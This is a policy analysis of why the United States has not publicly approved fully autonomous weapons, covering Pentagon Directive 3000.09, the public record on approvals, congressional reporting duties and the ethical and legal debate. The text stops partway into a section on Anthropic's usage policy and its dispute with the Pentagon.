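# Why the United States Has Not Publicly Approved Fully Autonomous Weapons

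## What a fully autonomous weapon is and how the Pentagon reviews one

Once switched on, a fully autonomous weapon finds, chooses and attacks targets with nobody watching who could stop each attack. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) does not forbid such weapons. Since November 2012, it has required nearly all of them to pass a special review by three of its most senior officials, once before development and again before use. It has not publicly confirmed that any weapon has passed. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose latest public version dates from January 2023. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but it had not appeared by early December.

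### Who picks the target

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American debate therefore relies on the directive's definitions, which depend on who selects the target.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the machine does much of the rest. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a gunner picks out a particular tank and launches, and the missile steers itself to it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also allows the software to detect and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already chosen and time the shot. A missile that locks on only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous, as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

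The operator must still choose the individual target or "specific target group". Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So a soldier who sends a weapon against six particular tanks on a road has selected the targets, while a soldier who sends it against any tank of a given model has left the weapon to select them.

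A human-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can watch it and stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. It tracks and fires without waiting for an order because a missile seconds away leaves little time to give one. The directive's term for such weapons is "operator-supervised", and their design must let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions.

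A weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human supervisor is fully autonomous. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. Two of these munitions could look identical from the ground and differ in autonomy. The munition is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target through a camera link, and fully autonomous if it recognises a target with its own sensors and dives with nobody watching.

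The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon differs from everyday usage. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." and expressly includes supervised systems. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, though not a fully autonomous one. So it can be true both that the Navy already has autonomous weapons at sea and that the Pentagon has never publicly approved a fully autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary does not define "fully autonomous."

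The definition also doesn't mention artificial intelligence. A device that follows a few fixed rules can meet it, and a semi-autonomous missile may rely heavily on machine learning. A Pentagon official said in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that not every autonomous weapon will use AI, though AI would probably play a growing part.

The United States does not require a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. Writers on the subject use the phrase for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 directive doesn't use it either. Officials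 still do. In a Bloomberg report of June 2026, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, one official promised that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the promise is unclear without a list of which decisions are critical. The same report described a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, that treats the human in the loop as current practice and anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

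### Human judgment and testing

The directive covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. (A mine goes off with no operator anywhere near, which makes its absence look odd, but the directive has excluded mines since 2012.)

The policy's central standard is that every weapon it covers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase. Senior officials reviewing a weapon look for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", which is broad enough to include a commander deciding where, when and against what to launch the weapon without controlling it afterward. The reviewers decide how much judgment is appropriate for each weapon.

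The testing duties also apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Engineers check the hardware and software, and testers then run trials, including operational trials under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. The results should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it cannot, will break off or return to an operator for further input. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that its algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. Later software changes require further tests to make sure they have not damaged a safety feature.

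These requirements are meant to reduce the risk of unintended engagements, not eliminate it. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving perfect safety by never engaging anything. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves the work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering.

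Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" matters most for autonomous weapons because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. In practice, AI projects seem to follow the principles less strictly than the written policy requires. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a congressional watchdog's survey of ten officials on ten AI projects, four of whom said that their requirements did not align with the related Responsible AI tenets. The sample is tiny and includes both weapons and other tools.

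### Two approvals, six signatures

The senior review is in addition to these general duties. Before a weapon enters formal development, three people must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces. Before it is fielded, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers supports them and, on request, advises a military service on whether a weapon needs the review. If the reviewers do not approve a weapon, the directive's flow chart reads "Do not develop or field the system."

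The first trigger point, formal development, begins at what acquisition officials call Milestone B for the largest programmes, and for others after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Research before that point needs no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. The second trigger point, fielding, means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A research team could therefore fly a fully autonomous armed drone on a test range without any of the six signatures, and film of the flight would not show whether the weapon had been approved.

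### Exemptions and the waiver

Whether a weapon needs the review depends on its intended use as well as on its degree of autonomy.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no mode intended to work autonomously | No |
| Supervised, defending a base or vehicle with people in it, against objects, when attacks come fast or in great numbers | No |
| Supervised, defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel, against objects | No |
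| Autonomous, supervised or not, using only non-lethal and non-kinetic force (such as some jamming) against objects | No |
| Supervised, used outside those defensive roles or against people | Yes |
| Unsupervised, using lethal or kinetic force | Yes |

The Phalanx clearly fits the exemption for crewed platforms because a crew supervises it, it protects the ship they are on, and it shoots at missiles. But whether a weapon needs the senior review does not depend only on whether someone supervises it. A supervised swarm of armed drones that hunts tanks needs the review because hunting is not local defence, while an unsupervised jammer aimed at enemy equipment is exempt. Any autonomous weapon that uses force against people needs the review, however closely someone supervises it, because every exemption for autonomous weapons covers only "materiel targets".

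Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements and undergo a legal review. Pentagon acquisition rules are also supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The record matters because the categories depend on what a weapon is *intended* to do. A software update might turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one without any change to the airframe. Commanders in the field may not make or use such a modification without the approval required for the new use.

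The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The Pentagon must still test the weapon, design it for human judgment and review its legality, because other parts of the directive require these steps, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone has taken them. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish an approval, a refusal or a waiver.

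### A drone that hunts radar vehicles

Suppose the Air Force wants a small armed drone to clear a path for its aircraft. The drone will fly to an area of enemy territory, search for emissions from vehicle-mounted air-defence radars, compare the signals and images it collects with a stored library, and dive onto a match. Jamming will probably cut its radio link, so no one will supervise it.

The programme office could not avoid senior review by arguing that the drone is semi-autonomous because a human chose radar vehicles as the thing to attack. "Radar vehicles of this type" is a class of targets, which does not meet the directive's definition of a group. The drone would be semi-autonomous, and would not need the review, if planners gave it one particular battery that they had already located and it only homed in on that battery. None of the exemptions applies, since the drone has no supervisor,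 is not used for local defence and carries a warhead. Adding the hunting software to an existing remotely piloted drone would not avoid the review either, because the directive treats an autonomous modification of a non-autonomous weapon as a new case.

So the request goes to the under secretary for policy. Before formal development, the three reviewers must verify seven things, first that the design leaves room for human judgment. In the Air Force's case, an officer would have to exercise that judgment before launch by setting the area and hours of the mission, knowing which friendly, civilian and enemy radars operate there. The reviewers then check that the drone will stay within those limits. If a weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can only break off, so the engineers need a reliable way to make it do so. The reviewers also consider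 the risks to everything that isn't a target, since an airport radar may resemble a military one and a military radar may stand next to a clinic. Finally, they check for safeguards against failure and tampering, a test plan that includes decoys and enemy crews who switch their radars off, a plan for following the AI principles if the recognition software uses AI, and a preliminary legal review.

Several years later, the Air Force might have a working drone and ask to field it. The seven checks before fielding address similar topics to the earlier ones, but plans are no longer enough. Tests must have assessed how the drone performs under realistic conditions and shown that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour discovered in use. Operators need training that covers the limits of the drone's autonomy, a display they can readily understand, and clear procedures for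 activating and deactivating its functions. Deactivation is difficult when the drone is beyond radio range, but the directive does not say that the procedures must work at every moment of the flight. A monitoring system must also be in place to detect changes in the environment or the incoming data. After the lawyers complete their review, the three officials decide whether to approve fielding.

The Air Force might later want the same drone to hunt artillery, or to work in a very different setting against new countermeasures. If that change went beyond what the officials had approved, the drone would go through both stages again.

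### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The stated purpose of the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Its list of possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduced at the time, includes human error, software bugs, lost communications, enemy hacking and infiltration of the supply chain. Throughout, the directive pairs unintended engagements with a second danger, the loss of control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties". It is a safety document that bans no type of weapon and does not address whether a machine should take a human life at all.

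The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost its communications link would not start choosing new targets for itself. The 2023 version drops that rule. Instead, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review only if they have no mode intended to work autonomously, so a drone designed to take over target selection when its link failed would need the review.

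Most of the other revisions are similarly modest. In 2012 the same three officials approved a weapon at both stages: the under secretary for policy, a single under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon later split the acquisition post in two, so one of the signatories now changes between stages, and the vice chairman replaced the chairman. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new, as is the allowance for networked defence, which lets a weapon protect a base from elsewhere. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons still excludes human targets, but the directive now does this by limiting the weapons to materiel instead of barring them from "selecting humans as targets". Reviewers must now consider the area of an attack and the risks to non-targets, as well as the attack's timing. Paul Scharre, who led the group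 that drafted the 2012 directive, highlighted a new requirement that relevant personnel be able to understand and audit the technology (Scharre 2023). He connected it with the rise of deep learning, whose inner workings are often opaque.

The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording more accurately reflects what testing can show, but it also sets a lower standard. The 2012 version did not allow officials to waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, though the directive still separately requires a legal review.

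Supporters and critics of the policy agree that the 2023 update changed little. Horowitz described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years. In its announcement, reprinted as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon said the core was unchanged and cited new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment as reasons for the update. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, also found no radical change, and partly for that reason judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

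### The update ordered in June 2026

The next revision may go further. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, required the Secretary of War to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

The memorandum does not specify what should change, but it requires the update to reflect the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the administration's general AI policy. That policy calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials would surely count a review that requires six signatures as one. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If applied strictly to weapons, that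 definition would be hard to reconcile with a drone that flies out of contact.

Readers of the memorandum expressed their own hopes and fears about what it left open. A legal commentary on Mondaq said it could signal a major change in autonomous-weapons policy. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about a hurried revision that would compress testing or curtail human judgment over the use of force, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks to American and allied troops. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for a wider definition that would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, whichever drone or missile carries out the strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, preferred to update the existing definitions.

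No published reissue had been found by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. One may exist, since official documents can take months to appear in searchable form. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest version the public can check, but it may no longer be in force.

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a command that would use such weapons. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target of initial operations by 1 October 2027. The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, so unless the update provides otherwise, the new command would need the same approvals as the rest of the department before fielding a weapon like the radar-hunting drone.

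## What the public record shows about approvals

The public can't check directly whether any weapon has passed the senior review, because the Pentagon doesn't publish its decisions. The available evidence is a few remarks by officials, summaries by Congress's researchers, and laws that require the Pentagon to report to committees. There is fairly strong evidence that no weapon passed the review in the years up to 2019, but much less information about the period since 2022.

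### What officials have said since 2019

The clearest and oldest official answer came in March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". If so, no weapon had won approval through it in the directive's first six years. But the spokesperson did not say whether any weapon had met the criteria for review. As Breaking Defense pointed out in 2023, either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or any that did had received a waiver. Programme offices may also have designed weapons to avoid the review because the procedure was unclear. Scharre told the outlet that the 2012 directive required a review without explaining how to get one or whom to ask.

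In 2023 officials stopped answering questions about reviews of particular weapons. On 30 January, five days after the new directive came out, an official briefed campaign groups by telephone. According to Human Rights Watch, he said that staff were constantly discussing which weapons might need review, but that he could not comment on individual ones. Horowitz gave much the same answer that summer. In September a spokesperson declined to discuss particular weapons and had nothing to add about systems that "have gone through or are currently going through" the process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* described the silence as a de facto standard, for which the Pentagon gave no explicit reason.

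A senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy went a little further at a conference in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop that "we have started that process", but was unsure how much to disclose because "it's not unclassified". The specialist may have meant that at least one weapon had entered the review, or only that the new procedures were operational. Even if a weapon had entered, it might have been at the first stage, years from use, and the reviewers might later have rejected it.

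The switch from "none" to "no comment" is weak evidence that something had changed. If the answer had still been "none", officials could easily have repeated it. But an office that answers "none" every year reveals a secret programme the first year it declines to answer, so a blanket refusal makes sense even when there is nothing to hide. The switch makes it somewhat more likely that a weapon had entered the review, but it barely suggests that one had passed.

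The nearest thing to a denial since then came in June 2026, when an official responding to Bloomberg's questions about the revised targeting doctrine said that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", in a statement carried by NDTV. Taken literally, this rules out a lot, but it doesn't settle whether the Pentagon has approved a fully autonomous weapon. It covers only AI, and not every autonomous weapon uses AI. It is also in the present tense, so it leaves out any weapon that has been approved but is not yet in use.

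That same month, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted another statement, which claimed that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such requirement. Both June statements promise a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", so they probably draw on the same press guidance. If that guidance is imprecise about what the policy requires, relying on its exact words about what the weapons do is risky.

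Tan, writing in July, thought the policy most naturally meant that the military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. Tan knew of no report to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon that it isn't deploying such weapons. The deadlines that Vincent reported in December for the new Autonomous Warfare Command add little evidence either way. They cover matters such as career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, and a one-page planning memo would be an unlikely place to announce a weapon's approval.

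### How the congressional researchers changed their wording

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, keeps a two-page summary of the policy, which many writers cite as evidence that the United States has no fully autonomous weapons. The summary uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that work without a human supervisor, so its statements about the inventory do not cover the Phalanx. Over four years, the service has made those statements steadily more cautious.

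| Edition | Does the United States have or develop such weapons? | Has any gone through the senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | It "does not currently have" them in its inventory and is not developing them | No |
| November 2022 | It is "not currently known to be developing" them | None "is known to have" |
| January 2025 | It is "not known to currently have" them in its inventory | No statement |
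| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | No statement |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) said that no fully autonomous weapons had gone through review because the United States was not developing any. Once the researchers were no longer sure of the premise, they could not keep the conclusion. The next edition, which Human Rights Watch quotes, added the word "known" to both halves of the sentence. By the 2025 edition, the sentence about reviews was gone. The 2026 edition reports only what officials have confirmed and makes no claim about the inventory itself.

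The researchers also rewrote the questions they suggest to Congress. In 2025 they asked whether the country should "initiate or accelerate" its development of these weapons. In 2026 they asked whether it should "slow or accelerate" it, and a country can only slow development that has already begun. They also dropped the words "if the United States chooses to develop" from a question about whether the existing reviews are good enough.

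The editions give no reason for the changes, so the changes don't establish that the researchers had learned of a weapon. A careful analyst would also have had to hedge once the Pentagon stopped answering questions, but that can't fully explain the first change, which came in November 2022, two months before the refusals at the January briefing. Perhaps officials had already become less forthcoming in private, or perhaps an editor noticed that nobody outside the Pentagon could confirm the older sentence. All three of the editions quoted directly also describe these weapons as "not yet in widespread development". The new wording weakens the case that no such weapon exists, but it is not evidence that one does.

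### How a weapon could enter service without a public approval

The exemptions for lethal weapons all require a supervisor, so in principle a fully autonomous weapon can't use them. In practice, the supervisor may lose contact with a networked defence stationed elsewhere. Breaking Defense reads the policy as allowing such a weapon to keep firing if the network fails and its remote operator can no longer see it or give it orders. A government lawyer could object that the exemption covers only weapons supervised by an operator. But if Breaking Defense is right, a weapon that never needed the senior review could end up fighting with nobody able to stop it.

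Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, found a similar gap in the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The word "defending", he told Breaking Defense, "is doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could open fire, and no senior official would have had to approve the cannon. The exemption allows attacks only on equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

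A capable weapon could also avoid the review through an unannounced waiver, or because the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous. Tan argues that some weapons can already work fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The classification depends partly on how broadly "specific target group" is interpreted. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are attacking the group a person selected or choosing targets for themselves.

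The simplest possibility is that a weapon has passed both stages of the review but the approval, and perhaps even the weapon's existence, is classified. The August 2023 remark suggests that officials treat at least part of the review process as classified.

The review has two gaps. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and Human Rights Watch notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. Experimental weapons also don't need approval until they enter formal development. In 2023 Breaking Defense described even the most advanced programmes as still experimental, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship. A newer project that Tan mentions, Whiplash, aims to build autonomous armed jet skis and could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

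Outsiders see very little of this work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, and KJZZ called even that a rare look inside. Some of the ten identify targets automatically, which systems in any of the directive's categories could do.

### Two drones with disputed autonomy

The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril, show how much a weapon's classification depends on how it is described. Anduril links them through Lattice, its AI software platform. According to Tan, the linked drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a "hunter-killer" swarm. The company advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator and has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which makes it a human-supervised weapon.

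Anduril's chief executive described the Altius differently in a 2023 interview. He said that when the drone finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous.

A supervised Altius that targets vehicles would need the senior review, but a semi-autonomous one with no autonomous mode would not. Neither would be a fully autonomous weapon, because an operator watches in both cases.

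Both accounts also come from the manufacturer. Tan cites no Pentagon decision on how to classify the drone, and officials decline to discuss individual weapons. The marketing terms aren't reliable evidence either, because contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, as Tan warns. If the requirement for an operator's consent is a setting that someone could switch off, rather than built into the drone, the Pentagon would have to decide whether the drone has an autonomous mode that merely goes unused. The written record of any exemption may show how the requirement works, but it isn't public.

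The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American manufacturer AeroVironment, is easier to classify, at least in its earlier versions. Tan reports that an operator largely piloted the munition and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, its guidance system could still pursue the selected target. Even then it was semi-autonomous, as a fire-and-forget missile is, because a person had chosen the target. That reasoning would not cover a version that could look for a new target after losing the first.

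Official statements about drones in general don't settle such cases. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, DefenseScoop reported. Her statement implies that a Replicator drone doesn't necessarily select its own targets, but it doesn't rule out that some do.

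### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has used three annual defence acts to give itself more information than the public has. The Congressional Research Service sets out the duties they impose. Section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would fall under this rule. If the Pentagon issued it on the last day allowed, 3 September, the committees should have been notified by early October.

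The most relevant provision is Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act, which requires a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems" every year through 2029. Each report should state whether the Pentagon has approved any such systems. The requirement doesn't imply that it has, since a report could state that there was nothing to disclose.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers under the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive. It places this duty in a new section 130g of title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, according to *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the copy of the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The requirement is permanent law, so it doesn't expire with the year's budget.

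None of the reports or notices appears to have become public. The Congressional Research Service describes all three duties in its March 2026 edition but cites no document that the Pentagon has submitted under them. The committees may have received reports that they have not released, or the Pentagon may have missed its deadlines. The duties cover changes of policy, approvals, deployments and waivers. Even if the Pentagon complied fully, its reports on autonomous weapons would not need to list a drone that it had decided was semi-autonomous, and Congress would have to ask about that drone separately.

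Gallego had heard nothing from Hegseth's office when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent his letter about the coming update. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed stronger rules in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it simply by reissuing the directive. It would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill's prospects were uncertain when Liang wrote in the summer, and the House version left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

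As of early December 2026, no official had publicly confirmed the approval of a fully autonomous weapon. The last official statement that the review had never been required dates from 2019. September 2022 was the last time the Congressional Research Service wrote without qualification that no weapon had gone through the review. The Pentagon could have approved one since then without the public knowing, but no published evidence shows that it has.

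## The case for keeping the decision to kill with people

Many people oppose Pentagon approval of fully autonomous weapons, but for different reasons. Some believe that a machine should never decide who dies. Others think that no machine can make the judgments the law of war requires, or that nobody would be held responsible for its wrongful attacks. Still others object only that today's machines make too many mistakes. Better technology should satisfy this last group once tests show few enough mistakes, but people who think killing must be a human decision would still object to a machine that never hit the wrong target.

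### Whether a machine may decide who dies

The moral argument concerns what a killer owes the person killed. War permits soldiers to kill, but on this view someone who understands what a death means must first judge that it is right to kill these particular people. A weapon that compares sensor data with a stored pattern understands nothing about the life it ends. It also cannot show mercy. A machine built to attack every lawful target in an area would always attack a sleeping enemy, whom a soldier could lawfully shoot but might decide to spare.

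Human Rights Watch notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since 2018 described weapons that could target and attack people by themselves as "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are. The treaty would also ban any weapon that selects and attacks targets without "meaningful human control".

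One reply is that people already kill without choosing each victim. Artillery crews fire at a map reference without knowing exactly who is there. An officer who sends the radar-hunting drone into an area for two hours has also decided that the crews of any enemy radars there may die. The two decisions differ in how much they leave open. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A week over a province leaves far more open than two hours over a stretch of desert. If that is what matters, the moral argument supports a ban less than it supports tight limits on time and area, which the directive already has reviewers consider.

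The moral view is harder to defend if the machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, as the U.S. government has argued some could. Anyone who holds that view regardless of accuracy must then accept extra civilian deaths to keep the decision human. That isn't absurd, since many people would refuse to authorise torture even if it saved lives on balance. But the civilians killed as a result would have had no say in whether to accept those extra deaths.

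It is also unclear which weapons the moral argument rules out. It hardly applies to a Phalanx that shoots at missiles. The radar-hunting drone looks for a vehicle, but its warhead kills the crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target humans and restrict many others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If it is wrong for a machine to choose who dies, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable when the victims are inside a vehicle. Supporters of the distinction can say that a military radar is nearly always a lawful target, whereas a person's status depends on what that person is doing. This is a good legal reason to treat the two differently, but it does not rest on the moral argument.

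American policy does not adopt the moral argument, since the three reviewers may approve an autonomous weapon that targets people. It does treat such weapons more strictly, because none of them can be exempted from the senior review. Human Rights Watch gives the Pentagon limited credit for this distinction, observing that the directive makes it mainly by loosening the rules for weapons aimed at objects.

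### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The legal argument relies on three duties. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a rule called proportionality. They must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, such as checking the target and calling off an attack if the facts change.

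A machine that can recognise a tank may still be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate. Distinguishing them may require interpreting behaviour, because a man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder still because it compares two unlike things, expected civilian harm and military advantage, and the advantage depends on the commander's plans. Destroying a radar is worth a great deal if bombers are on their way and much less if headquarters cancelled the raid an hour ago. A drone without a radio link would not know about the cancellation, and it might not notice that an ambulance convoy had parked beside the radar since launch. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments, and that the ICRC considers the effects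 of these weapons hard to predict and limit.

The U.S. government replies that the law of war binds people, not weapons. The officer who launches the drone, rather than the drone, must weigh the value of a radar against the lives of the people nearby, and must choose an area and a time in which that judgment will still hold when the drone strikes. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policy leaves it to a person to judge whether a planned use would be careful and lawful. The service also quotes a government paper of August 2018, which says that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting.

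This reply is persuasive for a warship on the open sea or a radar in an empty desert, where little is likely to change in an hour, but weaker for a target in a city. Although a cruise missile also flies for a long time after launch, its crew can study the chosen target and its surroundings beforehand. The officer who launches the radar-hunting drone has to judge proportionality for a target that nobody has found yet, and can only estimate what usually stands near an enemy radar in that area. The legal argument therefore gives strong grounds for keeping such weapons out of crowded places and limiting how long they search, but it does not show that every use of them would be unlawful.

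Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" to the directive's "judgment" because control includes physically stopping a weapon as well as deciding. The radar-hunting drone, for example, lets its officer exercise judgment but not control. American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word "control" at the UN, and the Pentagon removed several uses of it from the 2023 directive. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

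Human Rights Watch also objects to a small change in the definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 it meant force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. The organisation fears that the new wording leaves out civilians hurt when a weapon strikes its intended target or wrecks infrastructure they depend on. The official said the Pentagon had meant to broaden the definition. The proportionality rule still covers harm of this kind to civilians.

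### Who would answer for a wrongful attack

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes an airport radar for a military one and kills the technicians. The officer who launched it followed the training, the testers had reported an error rate that their superiors accepted, the programmers had finished their work years earlier, and senior officials had signed the approvals. Criminal law generally looks for someone who meant the harm or knowingly took an unjustifiable risk, and perhaps none of these people did. Critics fear that autonomous weapons would make such cases common and that victims' families would often have nobody to hold responsible.

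The United States answers that whoever decides to deploy a weapon remains accountable for that decision. An officer who sent the drone toward a busy airport, knowing that it confused civil and military radars, could not blame the software. A state is also responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Ordinary weapons already cause deaths for which no one is to blame, as when a missile in good condition develops a fault in flight and hits a house.

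These points narrow the gap but do not close it. Investigators would need to know what the weapon detected and why it attacked, which is one reason the Senate's draft rule on recording target selection matters. It is also fair to hold an officer responsible for a weapon's known faults, but much less fair to do so for behaviour that no one could have predicted from its tests. The objection about responsibility is therefore strongest against unpredictable weapons, and engineers could weaken it by making weapons more predictable.

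### Anthropic's refusal

The practical argument is that machines may one day select targets by themselves but should not be trusted to do so now. Sceptics answer that machines should be compared with tired and frightened soldiers, who also make mistakes, and that a machine may be reliable at one task and hopeless at another. The Pentagon agrees with part of the practical argument, since the directive requires tests before fielding. It disputes who should decide when a system is reliable enough, and in 2026 it quarrelled with one of its own suppliers over that question.

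Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a large language model. Such models are software trained on huge datasets to produce text and, when connected to tools, carry out tasks. Judge Rita Lin described the quarrel, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

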